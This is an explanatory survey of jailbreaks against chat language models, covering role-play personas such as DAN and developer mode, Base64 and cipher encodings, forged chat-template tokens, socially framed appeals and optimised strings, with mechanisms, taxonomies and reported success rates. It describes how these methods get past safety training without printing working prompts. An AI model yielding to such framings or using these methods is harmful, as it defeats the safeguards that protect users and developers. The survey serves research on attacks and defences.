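# Role-play, encoding and special-token jailbreaks of text language models: how they work, how often they succeed, and why research has favoured them over social attacks

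## How a chat model reads a prompt, and why its refusals can fail

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to text. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and jailbreaking has since become a research field with its own benchmarks.

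Many jailbreaks are structural, meaning they use a reusable rule to change the form or framing of any request. A role-play attack asks the model to answer as a character or inside a fiction. An encoding attack rewrites the request in a cipher, a rare language, code or another unusual notation. A special-token attack imitates the hidden markers that separate messages. Socially framed attacks use ordinary language to give the model the kinds of reasons, appeals or pressure that influence people. Researchers have studied structural attacks more, but this does not establish whether they work better.

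### One long sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as a list of numbers rather than as letters or words. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, often words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number. The model uses this list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again, building the whole response one token at a time.

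In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to make this prediction from an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model filled in George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began.

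A chat model needs more structure than that, so developers put every conversation into a chat template, a fixed layout with three traditional roles. The system message holds the operator's instructions, which the user normally does not see. User messages hold what the person types, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. Special tokens, which are reserved entries in the model's vocabulary, mark where each message begins and ends and who is speaking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes their meaning as structural, not linguistic. According to *MetaBreak* (2025), designers intend them to mean the same thing in any context.

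Suppose an operator tells the model to be brief and a user asks for the capital of France. The template puts the operator's instruction between opening and closing marks for the system message, then does the same for the user's question with the user's marks. It ends with an opening mark for the assistant and nothing after it, so the most likely continuation is an answer. The model produces one token at a time until it produces a closing mark, and the software then stops generating. When the user writes again, the software formats the whole conversation again with the new message at the end.

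The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's words and its own earlier replies as a single sequence. It treats the roles differently because it has trained on many conversations in this layout, and forged message boundaries exploit that training.

### What safety training adds

Lambert divides post-training, the stage after pretraining, into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns to produce the kind of answer preferred by people, or by models used in their place. A newer method rewards it for solving tasks whose answers a program can check. Safety training uses similar methods to teach refusal. Developers show the model refusals of harmful requests and reward it for producing them.

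What changes is a set of probabilities. After a harmful request, the tokens that begin an apology become very likely. No line of code inside the model compares the request with a list and blocks the answer. (Many services do add safety classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs.)

Researchers can see this learned tendency inside the model. As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a direction for refusal by subtracting the average internal state on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing that direction made chat models comply with harmful requests they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The word "single" was probably too strong,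 because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found distinct directions for them, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

A model's tendency to refuse can also depend largely on the first few tokens of its answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. It produced harmful output for 68.6% of them, but for only 2.1% when the experimenters forced its answers to begin with a short apology and refusal. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to open a reply. The safety-trained versions seemed to have learned mainly that, since their predictions differed from the base model's mostly over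 the first few tokens. When the experimenters supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained versions' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People do not naturally write examples in which an assistant starts to help with a crime and then stops. And once a model reliably opens with an apology, it almost never produces the bad openings that training could penalise.

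Those models are old now, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as a known property of current models. Thinking before answering does not obviously fix the problem. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the first thinking token could already predict well whether the model would refuse or comply (AUROC 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Switching thinking on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Much of the decision seems to happen around the point where the prompt ends and the reply begins. The predictive signal rose sharply near the end of the prompt, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) locates the model's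 assessment of harm mostly in the template tokens that open the assistant's turn.

Refusals can also depend on small differences in wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical figures about pyrotechnics. The model answered the one in neutral engineering language and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording. OpenAI responded by training GPT-5 on the safety of its output instead of the apparent intent of the request, though the model still has to learn this behaviour. The training reward is r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, each from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer can still score well. In a controlled comparison, this approach improved safety on requests with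 both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety on openly malicious requests about the same.

### Defining and counting jailbreaks

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give a definition that covers every attack discussed so far. Let P be a harmful request that the model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T and submits T(P). The attack succeeds if

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true,

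that is, if a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides that the response to the transformed request fulfils the original one. The judge looks at P, because T may have changed the wording beyond recognition. For an encoding attack T is a rewriting rule, and for a role-play attack it wraps the request in a story. An answer that wanders off the topic of P does not count, however strange or rude it is.

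The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which this condition holds. For example, if a model gives harmful answers to 1 of 50 requests when they are asked plainly and to 12 after the transformation, the ASR is 24%, against a baseline of 2%. Judges disagree about what counts as a success, so rates from different papers are often not comparable. A model can also achieve a low ASR by refusing everything, so Ri and colleagues report it alongside the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses.

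In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as any chatbot user does, but can adapt and try again. In a white-box attack, the attacker can also use the model's internals, including its parameters. Qi and colleagues forced the first words of an answer, which takes more control than a chat window normally gives, and Xu and colleagues exclude this method from their comparison.

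### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the most influential account of why jailbreaks work, proposes two ways safety training fails.

The first is **competing objectives**. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two conflict with the third. For example, the prompt may tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The model complies because the instruction is harmless in itself and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. It then has to continue from that phrase, and in ordinary text a refusal almost never follows such an opening. Role-play templates create the same conflict by giving the model many instructions about how to play a character.

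The second reason refusals can fail is **mismatched generalization**. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had apparently learned to read Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training probably included few if any Base64 requests.

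To test these ideas, the researchers ran 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The main set had 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks to find weaknesses before others do. The researchers labelled the outputs by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
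| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Same, with a neutral greeting instead | 6% | 0% |
| Ban on typical refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| Same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Popular role-play template | 75% | 0% |
| Combination of several techniques | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

The neutral greeting and the inverted rules are controls that keep the form of the attack but remove the part that should matter if the theory is right. Each of the 32 requests accounts for about three percentage points, so the first contrast on GPT-4 is seven successes against two, which is weak evidence. The second contrast, eight against none, is more convincing. Success rates for the best attacks remained high on a further 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks. The combination reached 93%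 on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude.

The role-play attacks had a success rate of zero against Claude, which is odd because Claude also refused a harmless control request written in the same templates. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role-play. It had apparently learned to refuse the format itself, but Base64 attacks still worked.

GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the reverse pattern. The popular role-play template succeeded on 97% of requests and Base64 on only 3%, mostly because the model could not decode it. GPT-4, a stronger model, could decode Base64 and was therefore more vulnerable to it. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix either failure. Larger models acquire more abilities that safety training must cover, and the conflict between objectives is part of the training method itself, which teaches a model to refuse but also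 penalises it for drifting too far from its base version. They also acknowledged that they could confirm their explanations only indirectly because the models were closed.

### What later work found inside the models

Researchers have since used open models to test these explanations more directly. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured two internal signals in Llama-3.1-8B, one for recognising harm and one for refusing. A well-known role-play template suppressed the refusal signal but left the recognition signal in place, much as competing objectives would predict. An attack that hides the request in program code suppressed both signals, so the model represented the prompt as almost harmless, roughly as mismatched generalization would predict. But an attack that rewords the request suppressed recognition while the refusal signal stayed active, which fits neither explanation neatly.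 This evidence is suggestive at best, because it rests on one attack per class.

The role-play result has stronger support. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared matched harmful and harmless requests with and without a role-play frame. Where role-play overturned a refusal, the contrast between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests kept 75 to 80% of its usual strength at the request itself, but only 9 to 14% at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Where the refusal survived, the contrast kept 26 to 30% at those opening tokens. Editing the internal states there could restore refusal, so they influence whether the model refuses. But the edits are imprecise, and a related one raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate on harmless requests by 87 percentage points.

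*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated harmful requests into 17 other languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average ASR rose from about 8% in the languages with the most training data to over 70% in those with less, counting every non-refusal as a success. In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, a classifier could still read the request's harmfulness from the model's internal states, but too little of that information reached the refusal mechanism. The classifier's accuracy fell towards chance only in the rarest languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu. Mismatched generalization therefore seems to cover at least two faults. The model may fail to recognize harm in languages that safety training neglected, or it may recognize the harm and still not refuse, which looks a good deal like what happens under role-play.

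In experiments reported in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), safety training on some kinds of unfinished prompt left the model more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. The paper suggests this happened because the model learned surface patterns and because breaking off to refuse conflicts with its pretrained habit of continuing coherently.

The two explanations are still a standard way to sort attacks, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them more cautiously, as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers still understand poorly.

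Later work has largely supported the forecast about scale. In 2023 Wei and colleagues guessed that a future GPT-5 might follow instructions in a simple cipher that GPT-4 could not handle reliably. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks using ciphers and rare languages often got past refusal but seemed to make the answers worse, and warned that more capable models might not have that problem. By September 2026, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) had reported a cipher attack that drew only gibberish from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 but worked on newer models, because they were the first able to use the cipher.

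## How jailbreaks are classified, and where structural attacks end and social ones begin

Jailbreaks can be classified by the fault they exploit, either competing objectives or mismatched generalization. Most classifications instead group them by what the attacker writes, but they disagree about which techniques belong together. As a result, reclassifying one common technique can change whether structural or social attacks seem more effective.

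### A harmless example

Suppose a book club runs a chat assistant and has told it not to reveal how this month's novel ends. A member asks for the ending and the assistant declines. Each family of attack changes that request in a different way.

In a role-play attack, the user gives the assistant a part to play, such as a talkative librarian in a story who has finished the book, and asks the question as a line in the scene. In an encoding attack, the user writes the question in another form, such as a cipher or a language with few speakers. In a special-token attack, the user imitates the chat template's markers so that the model mistakes part of the user's message for a message from the operator or for one of its own earlier replies.

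A socially framed attack gives the assistant a reason to answer. The member might say that a sick friend badly wants to know, or that the club's organiser has agreed. Or the member might instead ask about the mood of the last chapter, then who appears in it, then who survives, so that each answer reveals only a little more than the one before.

Strictly speaking, breaking the book club's rule is not a jailbreak. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *PIAtlas*, use "jailbreak" only for attacks on a model's safety training. They use "prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. The two overlap, and an attacker can change a request in the same ways for either purpose, so the spoiler can stand in for an answer that a model has learned to withhold.

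### Five ways of sorting attacks

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2024) sorts jailbreak techniques by the level of language they work on, and classifies the attacker's intent separately. Its five levels come from linguistics: orthographic (spelling and script), lexical (words), morpho-syntactic (word forms and word order), semantic (meaning) and pragmatic (what a speaker is doing with words in a context). Encoding is orthographic, while role-play and persuasion are both pragmatic, so the levels separate encoding from the other two but do not distinguish role-play from persuasion.

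For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models for work or for fun. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the interviews instead of testing categories chosen beforehand. From more than 2,000 tagged passages, they identified 35 techniques, which they grouped into 12 strategies under five headings.

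Inie and colleagues put encodings such as Base64 under language, along with stop sequences, which make a model treat the user's input as finished. They put persuasion and escalation under rhetoric, and split role-play between two headings, one for imagined worlds with different rules and one for characters and genres. Because they were classifying what people do, their list includes actions that leave the request unchanged, such as regenerating an answer or starting a new conversation. Some of their groupings look odd from outside, such as counting both writing to the model as if one were a professor and using the "DAN" template, which casts the model as a character without restrictions, as role-playing.

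Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, took families of techniques from the literature and used new attacks to refine them. They gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. One task, getting the model to disclose a hidden word, resembles the book-club example. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand and assigned several techniques to most of them.

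The resulting taxonomy has seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, encoding and obfuscation, goal conflict, and "data poisoning", which here means corrupting the conversation rather than the training data. Special-token attacks have no family of their own. The closest technique, listed under goal conflict, is prefix injection, in which the attacker adds text that the model treats as part of the conversation's history.

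Role-play and fiction appeared in 696 conversations, of which 105 succeeded (15.1%). The success rate was 14.4% for persuasion (36 of 250), 9.4% for encoding (13 of 139), and 6.4% for requests with no technique (7 of 110). The students used persuasion far less than role-play, but its success rate was about the same. This is weak evidence because a success counts towards every family present in the conversation, and a model this small may fail to decode many encodings.

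Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed the categories in *JailBound* so that a program could generate new tests from them. Each test combines an attack type, a risk category and a domain, such as persuasion, fraud and finance. They collected public jailbreak datasets, used a language model to relabel the prompts, and trained a second model on about 100,000 of the relabelled prompts to write attacks to specification. Of the nine attack types, one covers persuasion and deception. Another, "scenario nesting", groups role-play with fictional, educational and administrative settings. One type covers ciphers and another covers code or structured data, but special tokens have no type of their own. The labelling model could assign only one attack type to each prompt, so prompts that mix types go into a hybrid type.

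Damianakis and Psounis are the most explicit about what they classify, which is only how the text of an attack is built. They exclude the attacker's goal, the route by which the text reaches the model, and the method of finding it. They picture a model making six decisions before it acts on an instruction. Each decision depends on one part of the text, and each part defines a class of attack: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, and the form of the response.

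In the book club example, the cipher changes how readable the request is, the forged operator's note changes where it seems to come from, the sick friend changes the reason to comply, and the talkative librarian changes the situation. The other two classes cover commands, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and constraints on the reply, such as a fixed opening. The six decisions simplify how models behave and do not describe their architecture. Damianakis and Psounis would add a class if someone found an attack that did not fit the existing six.

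They used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 8,663 attack templates, and its labels closely matched the first author's on a sample of 300. A template can belong to several classes, and the median template from published benchmarks belonged to two. They also compared 44 earlier classifications and found no two that divided up attack construction in the same way. Only 8 of the 29 in the main comparison have a category for forged conversation structure, the class that includes special tokens.

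Attackers do not seem to share this neglect. In a contest where people attacked a simulated email assistant with live defences, 76% of the sampled templates forged structure, compared with 35% in the benchmarks. Obfuscation was also more common in the contest (69% compared with 5%), as was social engineering (67% compared with 29%). Scenario framing, which includes role-play, was less common (4% compared with 14%). But this was one contest, about prompt injection rather than harmful answers, and only about 2% of the submissions achieved their objective, so what attackers tried may be quite different from what worked.

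| Classification | Role-play | Encoding | Special tokens | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Pragmatic | Orthographic | No level of their own | Pragmatic |
| Inie and colleagues | Possible worlds; fictionalizing | Language | Language | Rhetoric |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Impersonation and fiction | Encoding and obfuscation | No family of their own | Persuasion |
| Wu and colleagues | Scenario nesting | Obfuscation; formal language | No type of their own | Persuasion and deception |
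| Damianakis and Psounis | Scenario framing | Obfuscation | Structural spoofing | Social engineering |

All five schemes classify jailbreaks mainly by what attackers write or do. Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, object that such schemes explain little about why attacks succeed, and sort 43 published attacks by the weakness each exploits. Cipher attacks use input unlike the training data. Persona and persuasion attacks are in the same group because both draw on patterns of human behaviour that the model has learned, and both reduce its attention to the harmful part of the prompt. This grouping rests on the researchers' judgement rather than on measurements, but it suggests that role-play and persuasion are easier to tell apart in the text of a prompt than in how they work inside the model.

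### A working distinction

Structural attacks apply a reusable rule, while socially framed ones offer reasons, appeals or pressure. The better test for separating them is whether the added text gives a reason that might sway a person under the same restriction. Reusability alone is not enough, because an attacker can paste the same sad story in front of any request. A human host at the book club might give in to a member with a sick friend, but putting the question in Base64 would give her no reason to do so.

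Damianakis and Psounis count a claim of authority as social engineering if it is made in prose and as forged structure if it is made through tags or special tokens. A member who writes that the organiser has given permission is therefore making a social appeal, while one who claims the same authority by imitating the marks of a system message is making a special-token attack. They also class a role the user claims as social and a role the user gives the model as framing.

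### Hard cases

Some role-play includes an emotional appeal. In the "grandma exploit", users asked ChatGPT to speak as a dead grandmother who told bedtime stories from her years in a weapons factory. Inie and colleagues classify it as a form of distraction, under persuasion. Under Damianakis and Psounis's rules, it has two parts: the character changes the situation, and any appeal to grief gives a reason to comply. A book-club version would have the assistant play a late grandmother who always read the last chapter aloud to a child who misses her. This belongs to both families because it would still be role-play without the grief and a plea without the character. A study that counts it under only one family will credit that family with any effect of the other. Only a test that removes each part in turn could separate their effects.

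Academic pretexts cause more trouble for classification in practice because they are so common. Giarrusso and colleagues place requests presented as research under impersonation and fiction, in a category called benign context framing. This technique appeared alone in 51 conversations and with others in 240, so it accounts for up to 291 of the 696 conversations in their largest family. Damianakis and Psounis would call most of these pretexts social, under the rule that a real-world purpose is a reason to comply, while a fictional world is a frame.

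Wu and colleagues do not seem to have settled where the boundary lies. They class educational and administrative scenarios as scenario nesting, yet their example of persuasion is a user who claims to be writing a compliance report. The easiest rule to apply is whether the user presents the purpose as real or fictional. A club member who says she is writing an essay on endings is making a social appeal, even if the essay does not exist. If she asks the assistant to imagine a seminar where a professor explains the ending, she is using role-play.

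Researchers classify multi-turn escalation in different ways. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees wanted a model to explain how to turn the whole world into paper clips. The interviewee first asked how to get more paper clips, received sensible advice about building a factory, and kept asking for more. Inie and colleagues classify this as persuasion and compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone who grants a small favour becomes more likely to grant a larger one. Giarrusso and colleagues call such escalation data poisoning. Wu and colleagues' category for instructions split across several turns could also cover some cases.

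Damianakis and Psounis treat escalation as an appeal to commitment and the number of turns as only a matter of delivery, which seems right. Escalation is social when each step relies on the model's earlier compliance. Splitting one question into pieces for the model to reassemble is structural, even if the pieces arrive in separate messages, because no piece offers a reason to comply. In the Rome study, gradual escalation alone succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations, a much higher rate than the persuasion family's, so counting it as social would raise the success rate recorded for social attacks.

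Computer-optimised strings are the hardest to classify. A program adds tokens to a request and repeatedly changes them to make a compliant answer more likely. The result often looks like gibberish, and a string found on one model sometimes works on others. Rao and colleagues classify these strings as lexical. Giarrusso and colleagues list them among their encoding techniques but count attacks that rely mainly on them separately, as automatic attacks. Automatic attacks had the highest success rate in the Rome study, 12 of 51 conversations (23.5%), though the students reused strings that other researchers had found.

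"Optimised" describes only how someone found a text. A program can also search for fluent stories or persuasive appeals, and Damianakis and Psounis would classify those by their content. The gibberish strings contain no reasons to comply, so they are not social. They do change the form of the input, and some are reusable, but nobody could write one by following a rule, so they fit poorly with role-play templates and ciphers. Zhou and colleagues add that modern defences catch nonsensical text more easily than natural prose. It is simplest to put these strings in a separate family.

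### Conflicting uses of "structural"

Researchers also disagree on what "structural" means. Rao and colleagues use it to refer to the sequence of words. Damianakis and Psounis use it only for forged conversation format, and put ciphers and role-play in other classes. StructTransform, which presents attacks that rewrite requests in formal syntaxes such as query languages, contrasts structure with content and counts encoding and role-play as content. The claim that structural attacks succeed more often can therefore mean three or four different things.

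The broad sense of "structural" groups role-play, encoding and special-token attacks for convenience, because an attacker can apply each of them to any request. But measurements by Chua and colleagues suggest that they work differently inside a model, since a role-play template left the model's recognition of harm in place while a code-based attack suppressed it.

The table below lists the families. Its defences draw on work by Damianakis and Psounis and by Zhou and colleagues, who match countermeasures to weaknesses by reasoning about how the attacks work, so they are sensible candidates but unproven.

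| Family | What it alters | Weakness it uses | Typical defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The situation in which the model judges the request | Skill at playing characters; safety habits tied to the usual assistant role | Training the model to refuse the same request inside stories and personas |
| Encoding | The notation of the request | Ability to read forms that safety training barely covered | Decoding text before checking it; safety training in more languages and formats |
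| Special tokens | Who seems to be speaking | Learned trust in the marks of the chat template | Strict separation of users' text from the template's own marks |
| Socially framed | The reason to comply | Helpfulness, and responses to social pressure learned from human writing | Training on persuasive requests; checking claims of authority outside the conversation |
| Optimised strings | The tokens around the request | Tendency to continue from a compliant opening | Filters for improbable text; checks on the output |

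## Role-play and fictional framing

A base model can continue a sermon, a police interview or a pirate's letter because its training text contains many kinds of speaker. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as teaching the model to play one character, the helpful and harmless assistant. If refusing is part of that character, an attacker can try to avoid a refusal by asking the model to play a different one.

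When a member of the book club asks plainly how the novel ends, the most likely continuation is a polite refusal, because that is what an assistant with the club's instructions would write. If the member instead writes a scene in which a visitor asks the talkative librarian about the last chapter, the model has a story to continue. Such characters answer questions in stories, and an apology from an AI assistant would be a strange next line. The instruction and the question are unchanged, but the response is now more likely to open with an answer than a refusal, and the opening strongly influences the rest. An order to stay in character adds the conflict that Wei and colleagues call competing objectives.

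### Four kinds of frame

In the best-known kind of role-play attack, the unrestricted alter ego, the user tells the model that it is now another AI that has no rules, then asks that AI the question. In the Rome red-teaming study, Giarrusso and colleagues counted 331 attacks that combined role-play with other techniques, and 240 of them used such an imaginary AI.

A fictional expert's job involves the forbidden subject, so an answer looks like part of the work, and the character doesn't need to show contempt for rules. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four such frames for their experiments, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical research.

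Nested fiction puts stories inside stories. In *DeepInception* (2023), the characters in one story invent a second, whose characters invent a third, and they work towards the answer the attacker wants with each layer.

The user can also claim that the model is running in a special mode, such as one for developers, in which its usual rules do not apply. This is hardly fiction, and Giarrusso and colleagues classify it as privilege escalation, a category in which 11 of 100 conversations succeeded. But the prompts people shared online often combined a special mode with an alter ego, so the two techniques have a shared history.

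### The prompts people shared in 2023

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed in the first weeks of ChatGPT swapped jailbreaks as screenshots on Twitter and Reddit and in group chats. One estimated that the active group had at most a dozen people. Inie and colleagues call the prompts fragile because developers kept updating the models, so a prompt that worked one day might fail the next.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way or posted them in places meant for jailbreaks. Three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared only one.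 But 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, and the most active posted 36 in 250 days.

To find families of prompts, Shen and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another, then used an algorithm to group similar ones. This gave 131 groups of prompts, which they called "communities". Only 11 had nine or more members. The earliest of these contained DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", and its close variants. DAN is an alter ego whom the prompt repeatedly describes as free of OpenAI's rules. This community appeared in the data on 8 January 2023 and stopped spreading after October. Another community added a claimed developer mode and several other tricks. Others had the model play two characters who disagreed, or set everything in a fictional world.

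The researchers tested five prompts from each of the 11 large communities on six models. They used 30 questions from each of 13 categories that OpenAI's policy prohibits, and asked each question five times. On GPT-3.5, the average attack success rate rose from 41.0% without a jailbreak to 68.5% with one, and the best single prompt reached 99.8%. On GPT-4, the average rose from 44.2% to 68.5%.

Those averages are hard to interpret, because the categories included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which the models often supplied without any jailbreak. On lobbying, the jailbreaks lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. Illegal activity is a better guide to what the jailbreaks could do, and there they raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

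The average success rate of the same jailbreak prompts fell from 67.1% on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to 10.3% on the November version, while the rate for questions asked without them stayed at about 41%. When Shen and colleagues put harmless questions into the failed prompts, such as a request to add one and one, the November version refused those too. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. Rewording the prompts partly restored their success rate, so the safeguard seems to have detected specific wording better than the underlying idea.

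### Old prompts and new fiction

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested three of the famous prompts on six models, with 100 harmful requests and five attempts at each. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked.

| Prompt | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 58% | 4% | 16% | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| DAN | 95% | 8% | 57% | 33% | 0% | 1% |
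| Developer mode | 99% | 9% | 59% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| AIM (another persona) | 100% | 5% | 33% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, fixed-persona prompts such as DAN worked less well than direct requests. Luo and Han attribute this to safety training against such personas, and they left these prompts out of the rest of their study. DAN can still work on small models that have had less of this training. In the Rome study, it succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations with Minerva-7B.

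Fictional framing still works. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, wrote 40 short stories containing harmful material and asked models for a literary analysis of each. They sent each story once, with no follow-up. Across 26 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, they report an average attack success rate of 71.3%. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate, at 47.5%, and the Qwen and Llama families had the highest, at about 91%. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones.

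The overall figure of 71.3% may be too high for all 40 prompts, because the breakdown by type of harm describes it as the result for the ten best-performing ones. The stories also contain some of the harmful material already, and a model that repeats it in an analysis gives the attacker less than one that supplies it from scratch. Bisconti and colleagues predicted that the tales would succeed more often than the same requests in plain prose or ordinary fiction, but they report a comparison only with poems from their earlier study. Even a much lower figure would still be well above the zeros in the table above.

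*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), which tested ten models with an automated multi-turn attack, also found that models which resisted direct attacks often complied when the request was presented as a scene in a political drama. This finding comes from reading the successful attacks, and the study gives no separate success rate for fiction. Overall, the attack succeeded on 97% of harmful requests against the Kimi K2 model, but on 42% when the model reasoned before answering.

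Anthropic's 2026 models seem harder to jailbreak in general. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated search that keeps revising its prompts succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1. Such a search can use any framing, so the figure only roughly indicates how often role-play would succeed.

### Which part of the frame does the work

A role-play prompt usually contains more than a role. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each of their four frames into a persona, a scenario, and closing rules about the task and the form of the answer. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on four open models.

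The scenario and the closing rules mattered most, and each had a larger effect when the other was present. Adding the scenario to the rules raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the rules to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4, so the persona contributed least, even though this family of jailbreaks is named after it. All four frames used respectable experts, and an alter ego like DAN may work differently. Still, the result would help explain how a story can succeed without giving the model a role.

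Besides measuring how the harm signal fades before the answer begins, Chowdhury and colleagues traced part of the scenario's effect in Llama-3.1-8B to three attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. When they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points. They guessed that the heads respond to the difference between acting out an activity and analysing it, but the effect changed with the wording of the instructions, so the question is still open.

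### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied where the default assistant sits among all the characters a model can play. They tested three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and oracle. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, under five instructions for playing it. They used a judge model to remove answers that did not show the role. For each role, they then averaged the model's internal states over the remaining answers, which gave the role a position in the space of those states.

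The main direction along which the roles differed was almost the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The default assistant was close to the evaluators' end, so Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average state of the default assistant minus the average state of the models in full character. The axis seems to exist before models are trained as assistants. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models along it, those models more often described themselves as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants.

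Pushing a chat model the other way, away from the assistant end, weakened its identity as an assistant. When Qwen was told to be an economist, its replies normally still identified it as a language model from Alibaba. After the push, they gave its birthplace as São Paulo.

To connect this with jailbreaks, the researchers used 1,100 pairs of a persona and a question from an existing dataset, covering 44 kinds of harm. With the personas, the models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the models towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers significantly. The models usually gave a harmless answer to the question rather than refusing. Some of the dataset is milder than the word "jailbreak" suggests. In one example, the persona is an author who wants women subjugated, and the harm lies in the opinions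 that follow rather than in dangerous instructions.

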